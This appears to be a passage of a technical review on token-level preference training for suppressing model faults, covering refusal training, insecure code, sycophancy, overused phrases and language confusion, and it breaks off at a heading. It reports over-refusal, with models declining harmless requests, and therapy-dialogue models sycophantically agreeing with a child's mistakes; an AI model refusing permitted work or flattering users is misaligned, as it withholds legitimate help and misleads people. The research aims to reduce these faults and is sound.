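Refusal training uses a polite refusal as the target for harmful requests, or "I don't know" for facts that the model should no longer reveal. The simplest version uses only the ordinary loss, while some unlearning benchmarks make "I don't know" the preferred answer in DPO. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on a standard mix of 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Both models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test requests, although the training never directly penalised harmful answers.

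Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Training on whole answers can also affect later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting preference pairs in stages suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

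The models Lu and colleagues trained also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Researchers call this over-refusal. Early in training, a smaller model gave refusals a probability of about 10% in response to a question about what happens when a hurricane forms.

Lu and colleagues explain this with the learning dynamics that Ren and Sutherland described. A training step on one prompt changes the answer to another roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are. These gradients measure how each prompt's logits depend on the model's parameters. Harmful requests and the harmless requests that resembled them had very similar gradients, and refusal training did not make them less similar, so a refusal learned for one spread to the other.

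Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before the usual refusal training. This stage pushes the representations of 250 harmless lookalikes and 500 harmful requests apart in the model's middle layers and leaves the later layers unchanged. For comparison, they also tried adding harmless lookalikes from the same source directly to the refusal training data. The table shows how often each model answered the harmless lookalikes in OR-Bench, which were not in the training data, how often it responded safely to harmful requests, and its accuracy on the science questions in OpenBookQA.

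| Model and training | Harmless answered | Harmful, safe response | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal training | 34% | 95% | 47% |
| With harmless examples added | 53% | 95% | 47% |
| With contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 59% | 93% | 45% |
| With harmless examples added | 59% | 91% | 45% |
| With contrastive refinement | 85% | 91% | 39% |

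Contrastive refinement greatly reduced over-refusal, but both models lost some knowledge. A judge also preferred their answers over the plain refusal-trained models' answers slightly less than half the time. Lu and colleagues note that the method does nothing specific to preserve what a model knows.

Contrastive refinement did less well in a later test on other models. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with fine-tuning on a mixture that already included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the share of harmless requests answered rose by three to seven percentage points in three models with refinement. On XSTest, another set of such requests, refinement lowered the share from 81% to 72% for Gemma-7B and from 90% to 84% for Llama-2-13B.

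Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the repetitiveness of refusals, which makes harmful training examples push the parameters in much the same direction, so their effects add up. On harmless lookalikes, this direction favours refusing over answering. The researchers' method removes this direction from the gradients for harmless lookalikes and uses a contrastive loss to separate the lookalikes from harmful requests. On the hard OR-Bench requests, Llama-2-7B answered 66% after ordinary fine-tuning, 69% with the contrastive loss alone, 72% with the gradient correction alone and 77% with both. Its safety scores stayed about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

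Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far refusals spread from the training examples. They took harmful training requests and removed the harmful part. For instance, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally and securely. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 4% of these harmless versions before training and 71% after. It still refused 71% after light rewording, 64% after more rewording and 45% when only the general idea remained. Refusals therefore spread to wordings absent from training, but this also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

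The choice of harmless training examples strongly affected how often the model refused harmless requests. Xue and colleagues trained the same model with either about 22,000 general instructions or only 248 harmless examples, which were derived from the harmful requests and so lay close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. The model refused 96% of school mathematics problems when trained with the general instructions, but only 1% when trained with the 248 examples. Refusals of hard but harmless OR-Bench requests fell from nearly 100% to 59%. However, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

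Developers can also train the model to give a better answer than a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI present one such method, which the company used in GPT-5. The method multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, to get the reward for an answer. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.2, while an equally safe general explanation that scores 0.7 for helpfulness would get 0.7.

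Yuan and colleagues compared the new method with refusal training on two versions of a model that otherwise had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The new model's answers were clearly unsafe a third less often. The automatic grader found that the new model gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these were probably less severe. The new method changed both the example answers and the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

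## Insecure code

A single word can make a program unsafe, even if the rest of the program is correct. In Python, for example, code that downloads a web page normally checks the site's security certificate, but adding `verify=False` turns that check off. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found security flaws in 40% to 76% of the code that language models wrote.

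Code is a closer test of localisation (training on only the tokens at fault) because an insecure program and its repaired version can share most of their tokens. Automatic tools can find many of the flaws, and running the model's programs shows whether it can still write code that works.

### What cancels in a pair of programs

Suppose the two programs in a DPO pair differ in one line. The rejected program has the first of these lines and the preferred program has the second.

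`requests.get(url, verify=False, timeout=10)`

`requests.get(url, verify=True, timeout=10)`

If c is DPO's coefficient for the pair, the total push on the model's parameters is

c · [ Σ ∇ log π(y⁺_t | x, y⁺_<t) − Σ ∇ log π(y⁻_t | x, y⁻_<t) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the part of the answer before it, and ∇ is the gradient. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to explain why DPO handles nearly identical answers badly. As with the rewritten answer about bread, the terms for the shared opening cancel, here up to `verify=`. Training then raises the probability of "True" and lowers that of "False". The terms for the shared tokens after that point cancel only partly, so training also changes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the flaw.

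Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution. Their own task was to extract facts from patients' messages or scientific abstracts and write them in JSON, a data format full of brackets and repeated field names. Only 20.0% of the tokens in one dataset and 13.4% in the other determined whether the extracted facts were right.

The extra terms in the formula don't weaken the update on "True" and "False", but updates for incidental tokens can interfere with it. Incidental tokens also count towards the margin, so c can shrink just because the model has learned to tell the programs apart by a variable name.

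DPO can make the right token less likely. Suppose a training step lowers the log-probability of "True" by 0.3, raises that of the other preferred tokens by 0.1 in total, and lowers that of the rejected program by 1. The margin grows by 0.8, so the loss falls, but if "True" started with a probability of 0.60, it would drop to 0.44. Fodeh and colleagues call this preferred-token erosion. It is the single-token counterpart of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in whole answers.

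Exact cancellation also has the drawback that DPO does not directly make tokens before the first difference more likely, even when the model is unsure of them.

### Localized Preference Optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* introduces Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which applies the preference loss only to the tokens that differ between the flawed and repaired versions of a program. To build the training pairs, the researchers gave GPT-4o descriptions of 534 security issues and the names of 75 Python libraries prone to them. GPT-4o wrote a flawed program, a repaired version with as few changes as possible, and an explanation of both. Two checkers, CodeQL and Bandit, still found flaws in 37.4% of the repaired programs. GPT-4o then revised these programs using the checkers' reports, which reduced the share to 12.7%. The dataset has almost 10,000 pairs.

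A program compares the two versions and marks the tokens that appear in only one. On average, it marks 15.6% of the insecure version and 26.1% of the secure one. The marks only roughly locate the fault. In one pair, the insecure version uses an outdated encryption protocol and skips the certificate check. The secure version corrects both, but it also adds a time limit and several lines of error handling, which the comparison also marks.

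LPO modifies SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and scores each answer by its average log-probability per token. The LPO loss is

L_LPO = −E [ log σ(Δ − γ) + α Σ_(t∉M⁺) log π(y⁺_t | x, y⁺_<t) ]

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) Σ_(t∈M⁺) log π(y⁺_t | x, y⁺_<t) − (β/|y⁻|) Σ_(t∈M⁻) log π(y⁻_t | x, y⁻_<t)

M⁺ and M⁻ are the marked positions in the secure and insecure programs, |y| is a program's length in tokens, and γ is the margin that training aims for. The second term in the loss, the regulariser, is the ordinary loss on the unmarked tokens of the secure program, weighted by α = 0.05. If every token is marked, the regulariser disappears and the loss is the same as SimPO's.

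The mask also removes a side effect of SimPO's averaging. Suppose the secure program has 120 tokens and the insecure one has 100. A token in their shared opening is pushed up and down in proportion to 1/120 and 1/100 respectively, which leaves it with a sixth of the penalty that "False" gets. Secure programs in the dataset are usually longer, so SimPO tends to penalise the text that both versions share.

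Before any preference training, the researchers fine-tuned each model to write an explanation of the flaw followed by the secure program. The table gives results for StarCoder2-7B, a model built for programming. SecurityEval consists of 121 unfinished programs that tend to elicit particular flaws, and the table shows the share of completions in which the checkers found any flaw. HumanEvalX and MBXP contain ordinary programming problems, and their scores are pass@1, the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt.

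| Training | Insecure, SecurityEval | HumanEvalX | MBXP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2 | 42.1 |
| SafeCoder | 49.8% | 42.1 | 52.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.6% | 38.2 | 47.5 |
| Then DPO | 31.8% | 38.4 | 47.5 |
| Then SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3 | 47.2 |
| Then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9 | 44.9 |
| Then LPO, no regulariser | 8.0% | 27.4 | |

DPO and SimPO did not reduce insecure outputs beyond what ordinary fine-tuning achieved, while LPO removed almost two thirds of those that remained. LPO had the lowest share of insecure outputs in 15 of the 16 combinations of four models and four security benchmarks.

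Comparing LPO with SimPO is close to a clean test of localisation, because both used the same pairs and started from the same fine-tuned model. However, full LPO also had the regulariser, a β of 10 instead of 2, a γ of 5.4 instead of 0.5, and a higher learning rate. The run without the regulariser kept SimPO's β and γ, so the fall from 32.0% to 8.0% is a better test of the mask alone, though the learning rate may still have differed. DPO and SimPO hardly changed the fine-tuned model's scores, so stronger training might have narrowed the gap.

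Some of the fall to 8.0% probably does not reflect more secure code. Without the regulariser, models tended to write incoherent code, which the checkers may not flag. The drop in the HumanEvalX score from 38.9 to 27.4 supports this explanation. The checkers were also used in creating the training data, so flaws they miss could persist through training and go undetected in the test.

Even with the regulariser, LPO could make models worse at programming. The share of Mistral-7B's outputs that were insecure fell from 27.4% after ordinary fine-tuning to 14.7%, but its HumanEvalX score dropped from 37.1 to 28.7, just above the original model's 27.4. On MBXP, all three 7-billion-parameter models lost about three points. The researchers read some of the failed programs and found needless complexity, such as extra error handling and roundabout replacements for simple functions.

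The programming scores may also understate the loss in programming ability, because the two kinds of test used different prompts. The security tests prompted the model to reason about security before writing the program, while the programming tests prompted it to write code immediately. The figures of 11.4% and 38.9 therefore don't show how often the model's most secure code works.

SafeCoder (2024) is also localised. It applies the ordinary loss to the marked tokens of secure programs and the unlikelihood loss to those of insecure ones. Its 49.8% is weak evidence about unlikelihood, because the published SafeCoder models learned from different examples. These models never produced one common flaw, SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands through a program's input. LPO made this flaw rarer but did not eliminate it, probably because its data contained few suitable examples.

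The quality of the pairs mattered about as much as the mask. With LPO on the pairs from before GPT-4o revised them, 30.7% of StarCoder2-7B's outputs were insecure, nearly as many as with SimPO on the revised pairs. Comparing two programs can mark the right tokens only if one of them is safe. Passwords written directly into the code remained common after training, and many of the "secure" examples contained them. If a password appears in both versions, the comparison leaves it unmarked, and the regulariser trains the model to write it.

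### Flaws left out of training

The researchers tested whether the training carries over to new kinds of flaw. They removed every pair whose flaw belonged to a class covered by SecurityEval or a second benchmark, LLMSecEval, then trained StarCoder2-7B with LPO on the rest.

| Training | Insecure, SecurityEval | Insecure, LLMSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| LPO without these classes | 16.6% | 18.5% |
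| LPO with all classes | 11.4% | 12.6% |

Most of the improvement carried over. This is a harder test than rewording a question, since the model had seen no example of the flaws that the benchmarks target. It is also good evidence that a penalty on a few tokens teaches a model more than just to avoid those tokens. The result on SecurityEval is even better than the 31.6% that ordinary fine-tuning achieved with all the classes included.

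It is unclear how much of this is due to localisation, because the researchers didn't train a model with DPO or SimPO on the reduced data. The classes also overlap. Checking input before using it helps protect a program against several kinds of attack, so a model can learn the remedy for one flaw from examples of another.

### Other ways to choose the tokens

Fodeh and colleagues handle near-identical answers differently. Their method, TAB-PO, keeps the DPO loss on the whole answer and adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on any preferred token whose probability is below 0.87. This protects uncertain tokens from losing probability, including those before the first difference, where DPO doesn't directly help. They tested how well models identified relations between concepts in SciERC, a set of scientific abstracts. Llama-3.1-8B's F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and invented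 relations, was 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning, 51.1 after DPO and 56.6 after TAB-PO.

The added loss appears to account for most of the improvement. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.25, so that the loss applied to far fewer tokens, a smaller Llama model lost 18 points on average on the patients' messages. Giving the critical tokens more weight in the preference loss, which is closer to what LPO does, never improved a score by more than 1.5 points. In this task, then, protecting the right answer mattered more than aiming the penalty precisely. But the goal was to pick the correct label, and a method that does this well may not be the best at suppressing a fault.

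Both methods need someone to build pairs of similar answers. In *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), the model instead learns the token weights during training. A small added network takes the reference model's internal representation of each token and outputs a weight, which is often exactly zero. One set of weights controls how much each token counts towards the preference, and a second set can control how strongly training keeps the model's predictions close to the reference model's at each position.

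Christopoulou and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews. At first, about 80% of the tokens had zero weight in the preference, but in some runs this share fell to 20% by the end. They suggest that the network first gives weight to the most informative tokens and then gradually to others. If so, the learned masks spread over many more tokens during training, even though a few words such as "good" or "weak" can determine whether a review is positive.

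Ignoring common tokens takes less computation. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that 69 kinds of token make up 55.1% of the text in a well-known preference dataset and 85.9% of what the two answers in a pair share. Their method leaves about 50 of the most frequent tokens, such as "the", commas and formatting marks, out of the DPO score. The model still reads these tokens as context.

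The table shows how often a judge preferred the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to those of a fixed opponent, after adjusting for length.

| Tokens left out of the DPO score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 25 most frequent | 48.2% |
| 50 most frequent | 53.1% |
| 100 most frequent | 42.7% |
| 50 at random | 50.2% |

The gain is small and depends heavily on the cutoff. Leaving out 25 common tokens did worse than plain DPO, though it should have helped a little if common tokens only added noise. Saini and colleagues tested general answer quality, not the removal of a fault. Leaving out common tokens could be harmful for code, because punctuation often matters. One standard repair for SQL injection passes the user's input to the database separately from the command. The change in the program can be little more than a comma and a pair of brackets, so a mask on frequent tokens would ignore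 much of it.

### Faults that fill more of the answer

Localisation should help less when the fault takes up much of the answer. *TD-DPO* partly tests this with its dialogue models for autism therapy, which sometimes agreed with a child's mistakes. GPT-4o marked the smallest sycophantic part of each of 503 such replies, on average 43% of the characters. This is a larger share than in the insecure programs, but the replies are only about 13 to 17 Chinese characters long, so the fault still covers just a few words. A sneering tone throughout a whole page would be a harder case.

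As with the code, one reply in each training pair is a light rewrite of the other, and a program finds the parts that differ. TD-DPO gives those parts of the rejected reply a weight of 2 and the shared parts a weight of 0.5, and leaves the preferred reply unweighted. The researchers compared this weighting with several variants on Qwen2.5-7B, using 182 test dialogues and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | Replies without sycophancy | Repeated 4-grams |
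|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.2% | 0.98% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 4.13% |
| DPO on differing tokens only | 87.9% | 0.45% |
| Weights on both replies | 90.1% | 1.41% |
| Weights on the rejected reply only | 92.3% | 0.33% |

Restricting DPO to the differing tokens suppressed only two more sycophantic replies out of 182, but it protected fluency by removing nearly all the extra repetition. The pattern was reversed for insecure code, where SimPO left the models' programming ability intact but failed to remove more flaws.

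The soft weights did better than the strict mask, although the difference of eight replies could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the improvement to the shared tokens, which they think keep the model's style stable. A more specific reason may be that training makes the shared opening of two replies more likely, because the preferred reply pushes those tokens up with a weight of 1 and the rejected reply pushes them down with a weight of only 0.5. LPO's regulariser has much the same effect. If both replies have the same weights, the two pushes cancel, and that version did repeat itself more. Part of TD-DPO's advantage may therefore come from extra training on good text.

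Another method in the comparison, ConfPO, trains only on tokens whose probability under the model is below the average for that answer. The resulting model avoided sycophancy in 70.3% of replies, far fewer than with plain DPO. The tokens ConfPO selected matched the sycophantic ones only slightly better than a random selection of the same size, with an F1 of 0.63 against 0.59. The model gave many sycophantic words a high probability, so ConfPO did not train on them.

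TD-DPO was also tried on multiple-choice questions in which a user suggests an answer that may be wrong. The preferred and rejected answers mostly just name different options, so they share little text to protect. TD-DPO reached 73.5% accuracy and DPO 70.8%, but the test set of about 250 questions is too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

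## Overused phrases and words in the wrong language

Readers recognise certain phrases as the work of a language model, such as a character's "voice barely above a whisper", and often call such writing slop. Models also sometimes switch language by mistake, for example putting Ukrainian words in a Korean answer. A program can find the token where each fault begins, and researchers have corrected both faults by training only at that position.

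### Blocking phrases during generation

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) measures overuse by comparing a model's stories with human writing. In 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. The paper collects the most overused words and short word sequences into lists of up to 8,000 patterns.

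The crudest way to enforce such a list is token banning, which makes the first token of each pattern practically impossible in every context. If the model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also removes "cat" and everything else that begins with that token. With 8,000 banned patterns, Gemma's writing score from a GPT-5 judge fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

The Antislop sampler acts only after the model has written a whole pattern. It goes back to the pattern's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where the strength s is between 0 and 1, and samples again. At s = 0.2, the probability falls to a hundredth, which is usually enough to change the word but still allows it where nothing else fits. If someone asks for an essay on tapestries, "tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. After the reduction,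 "tapestry" is still about twenty times as likely as "mural", so the sampler keeps it.

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern without lowering the quality score. But it slowed generation by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, because the model had to keep rewriting. Training the model avoids this slowdown, and the sampler supplies the training data. Each time the sampler goes back to replace a pattern, it records the text so far, the token that began the pattern and the plausible alternatives.

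### Several alternatives and a margin

Paech and colleagues use these records in Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the method that Liquid AI later applied to loops. Each example is an unfinished text, such as "Once upon a time, Princess". Here the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". For a longer phrase, the rejected token is its first token, which may be a harmless word such as "voice".

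The main part of the loss compares each chosen token with the rejected one:

L_pref = Σ w_c · log(1 + e^(m − z_c + z_r)) / Σ w_c

z_r is the logit of the rejected token, z_c is the logit of a chosen token, and the sums run over the chosen tokens. The margin m, 2 by default, is the lead that each chosen token should reach over the rejected token. The weight w_c is 1 while a chosen token is behind, shrinks as it moves ahead, and reaches 0 when its lead equals the margin. Training therefore concentrates on the chosen tokens that still lag and stops once all of them lead by the margin. With one chosen token and a margin of zero, the expression inside the sum would be the contrastive loss that Jiang and colleagues used against repetition.

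A chosen token whose logit is 2 higher than the rejected token's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. If one alternative has this lead, the rejected token's probability is at most 12%. If four have it, the maximum falls to about 3%. With several alternatives, training can therefore suppress the rejected token strongly while changing each logit only modestly.

Two further terms limit how far the logits move from their values in the reference model. The first lets the chosen and rejected logits move by up to 0.5 without penalty, then penalizes the square of any extra distance. The second penalizes any movement in the other tokens' logits and has eight times the weight. Paech and colleagues limit logits instead of probabilities because suppressing "Elara" necessarily raises the probabilities of other tokens, and limiting those probabilities would change unrelated logits to compensate.

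### The same tokens with DPO

Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma with DPO on the same final-token examples, but DPO used only one chosen token from each. With both methods, they trained only the last five layers and the output layer, and stopped when the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 85% of cases. In the table, "long stories" is a separate score for fiction of about 30,000 tokens, and lexical diversity is relative to the original model.

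| Training | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO did much more damage even though it penalised the same single tokens. The experiment therefore tests the shape of the loss, including the number of alternatives, but doesn't test whether tokens or whole answers are the better unit. It shows that moving DPO from whole answers to single tokens isn't enough to protect fluency.

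One likely cause is that DPO's push to separate the preferred and rejected tokens fades slowly. For one-token answers, its strength depends on how far the logit gap between the two tokens has widened since training began. With β at 0.1, as in this experiment, the push still has more than half its initial strength after the gap has widened by 10. By then the preferred token has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one, and FTPO would have stopped pushing long before.

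A larger β makes DPO's updates shrink sooner. With β at 1 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO lost less than 1% of the quality score but removed only 74.7% of the listed patterns. FTPO removed 94.4% with a similarly small loss. This comparison is fairer to DPO than the main one, where DPO's writing began to suffer at about 40% of cases won but training continued far past that point. Paech and colleagues don't report a version of FTPO with only one alternative, so it is unclear how much the extra alternatives contributed to its advantage.

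The ablation runs removed other parts of FTPO and continued until the chosen tokens won in 95% of cases or the data ran out. The last two columns show the average change in the logits.

| FTPO setting | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Rejected logit | Other logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Margin effectively off | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 | −0.4 |
| No limit on chosen and rejected logits | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 | −3.2 |
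| Strict limit on chosen and rejected logits | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 | +0.1 |

With the margin effectively off, the model collapsed into repeating single words, even though the untargeted logits had hardly moved on average. The limits apply only at the trained positions, so they probably can't prevent changes elsewhere in a text. Stopping early protects every position because it limits how far the shared parameters move.

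FTPO also worked on Mistral-Small-3.2, where it removed 89.5% of 1,000 patterns and slightly raised the quality score. Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged. Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer and removed 66.4%. FTPO mostly preserved general ability, though Gemma lost three points on MMLU with 2,000 patterns and none with 8,000.

The diversity scores show that DPO narrowed the model's vocabulary, but a high score doesn't mean that a model writes like a person. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared text from 18 recent models with human emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. Every model scored higher than the human text on its measure of lexical diversity in all four genres.

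### Phrases that were not on the list

The suppression figures cover only listed patterns. The test stories came from prompts not used in training, and a second set of prompts gave similar results, so the penalty worked in new contexts. It is less clear whether the penalty also reduced clichés that were not on the list. Paech and colleagues' software can search the model's writing again after the first ban to catch overused phrases that emerge as the listed ones disappear.

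The list of most overused words and phrases for a Gemma model trained with FTPO was closer to human authors' lists than that of any other model tested. This suggests that the training did not simply replace old clichés with equally distinctive new ones.

In an independent test of character names, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages, with about 200 stories per model. The models included Gemma 3 27B and a version of it trained with FTPO. The probability that two characters picked at random from all of a model's stories had the same name was 9.1% for the original Gemma and 4.4% for the trained version.

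| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Elara (42) | Elias (20) |
| With FTPO | Tiber (47) | Elias (18) | Flora (15) |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to avoid its 20 usual names | Hemlock (44) | Fitzwilliam (36) | Zephyr (24) |
| With FTPO, told to avoid its 20 usual names | Fitzwilliam (51) | Bram (14) | Wren (13) |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that new names become more common as training suppresses the listed ones, which they call the balloon effect. The first two rows support this only weakly. "Flora" is the only new name among the top three, and it appeared far less often than "Elara" had, so most of the repetition that training removed did not return under other names. The last row is better evidence that the tendency to repeat names remained. When the prompt ruled out the trained model's usual names, "Fitzwilliam" became even more common than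 "Tiber" had been.

In the same stories, the trained Gemma was the only model or method in the study that reduced the repetition of stock sentence openings. Their concentration halved in English, but the effect did not carry over to the equivalent habit in Spanish, where the most common opening was unchanged. Paech and colleagues build their lists from English stories, so the effect on English openings may come partly from listed phrases.

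A list also goes out of date. Roongta and colleagues found that "delve" and "tapestry", once seen as signs of AI writing, were no more common in the median model's text than in human text. Models still overused em dashes. The lowest rate for any model in any of the four kinds of text was twelve times the highest human rate, though the human texts were older, which may explain part of the gap.

### Whole answers in the right language

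*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced the term "language confusion" for a model's failure to stay in the language the user wants. It can affect a word, a line or an entire answer. Earlier attempts to train it away used whole answers.

In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) used Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) to train two small models on about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a preferred answer in Korean and a rejected one in English. ORPO's loss is the ordinary loss on the preferred answer plus a term that compares the two answers, and the method needs no reference model.

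The table shows how often the larger model, OLMo2-7B, wrote answers in which more than 90% of the sentences were almost entirely Korean. A higher sampling temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens.

| Training | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 46.0% | 0.5% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 89.4% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary loss on Korean answers | 99.7% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
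| ORPO | 99.7% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

ORPO clearly beat DPO but did no better than the ordinary loss alone, so the penalty on English answers probably contributed little to its success here. The penalty did affect probabilities, since Lee and colleagues found that ORPO separated the losses on Korean and mixed-language versions of given answers more than the other methods did. However, this did not reduce language mixing in the model's own writing.

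DPO's weakness may come from the training pairs. The rejected answers were entirely in English, so a model could widen the margin between preferred and rejected answers without learning to avoid an occasional foreign word. DPO and ORPO also used different optimisers and batch sizes. None of the methods noticeably lowered scores on a Korean multiple-choice test, but that was the only check on general ability.

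### Training at the first wrong token

In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) test a token-level alternative called Token-Level Policy Optimization. The model answers a training prompt, and a program finds the first token in the wrong language by checking each character's script. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) calls this position the confusion point. TLPO skips answers that have no confusion point.

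At the confusion point, the program takes the model's 16 most probable next tokens. The model extends each candidate by three tokens, because a single character may span several, and the program checks whether the result contains the wrong language. Each candidate then receives an advantage, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

A_i = p_i (R_i − μ) / Z

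Here p_i is the candidate's probability and R_i is its reward, which is higher for the right language. The average reward μ weights each candidate by its probability, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to one. In an example with four candidates, a reward of 1 for the right language and 0 for the wrong one gives μ = 0.6.

| Candidate | Probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
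| Wrong language | 0.4 | −0.50 |
| Right language, first | 0.3 | +0.25 |
| Right language, second | 0.2 | +0.17 |
| Right language, third | 0.1 | +0.08 |

Before scaling, this is the average update a model would get from sampling tokens at random and rewarding the acceptable ones. Calculating the average directly avoids the randomness of sampling, which may have suppressed alternative solutions in the mathematics experiments. Choo and colleagues use the probabilities as weights to preserve the model's preferences among the acceptable tokens. If the logits moved independently, the weights would slightly strengthen those preferences, because the logit of the most likely acceptable token would increase the most.

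The scaling keeps the update at a confusion point from shrinking as the wrong tokens become less likely. Training still slows down because the model makes fewer mistakes and TLPO skips answers that contain none. TLPO also limits each update in two standard ways. Its objective stops improving once a candidate's probability has changed by a set amount in one round, and it penalizes moving away from the reference model.

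Training with more candidates did less damage to general accuracy. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B on Korean, more than 99% of answers were clean with either 4 or 16 candidates, but general accuracy dropped by 4.4 percentage points with 4, 2.6 with 8, and less than one with 16. As with FTPO, the fault was easy to suppress, and the damage depended largely on how training treated the alternatives.

### Clean answers and general accuracy

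Choo and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The main setting allowed English words, which are common in technical terms and headings, while a stricter setting counted any English as an error. The table gives the share of answers with no wrong-language words and the average accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

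| Training | Clean, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean, strict | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| Ordinary loss | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |

TLPO gave a larger number of clean answers than any other method in both settings and lost the least accuracy. Every method lost accuracy in the strict setting, perhaps because these models rely on English for much of their knowledge. ORPO was slightly ahead of TLPO in that setting, though, when measured by the share of individual words in the right language (86.5% to 85.6%).

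Before training, 99.92% of words in the main setting were already acceptable. DPO led to more answers with no words in the wrong language but lowered the share of acceptable words to 99.72%, so the answers that still switched language must have contained many more wrong words.

However, nearly all of TLPO's lead over DPO in accuracy comes from one of the sixteen runs, Qwen3-8B in Japanese, where average accuracy was 68.1% after TLPO and 34.4% after DPO. Without that run, the averages are 57.41% for TLPO and 57.37% for DPO. The two methods tied on Llama, and DPO was slightly ahead on Ministral and Gemma.

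The failed run may still be evidence of a real risk. ORPO and the ordinary loss also did badly on Qwen3-8B in Japanese, with accuracies of 37.2% and 47.2%, down from 67.8% before training. After DPO, the model's score on a set of English mathematics problems fell from 74.7% to 7.9%, while its score on multiple-choice science questions stayed at about 90%. Token-level training may prevent occasional collapses like this, but one case isn't enough to tell how often they happen.

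TLPO's lead over DPO in clean answers also varies by model. In the main setting, about two thirds of that lead comes from Gemma-3-4B, where 98.6% of answers were clean after TLPO and 96.2% after DPO. For Llama, the figures were 99.4% and 99.2%.

### What else differed

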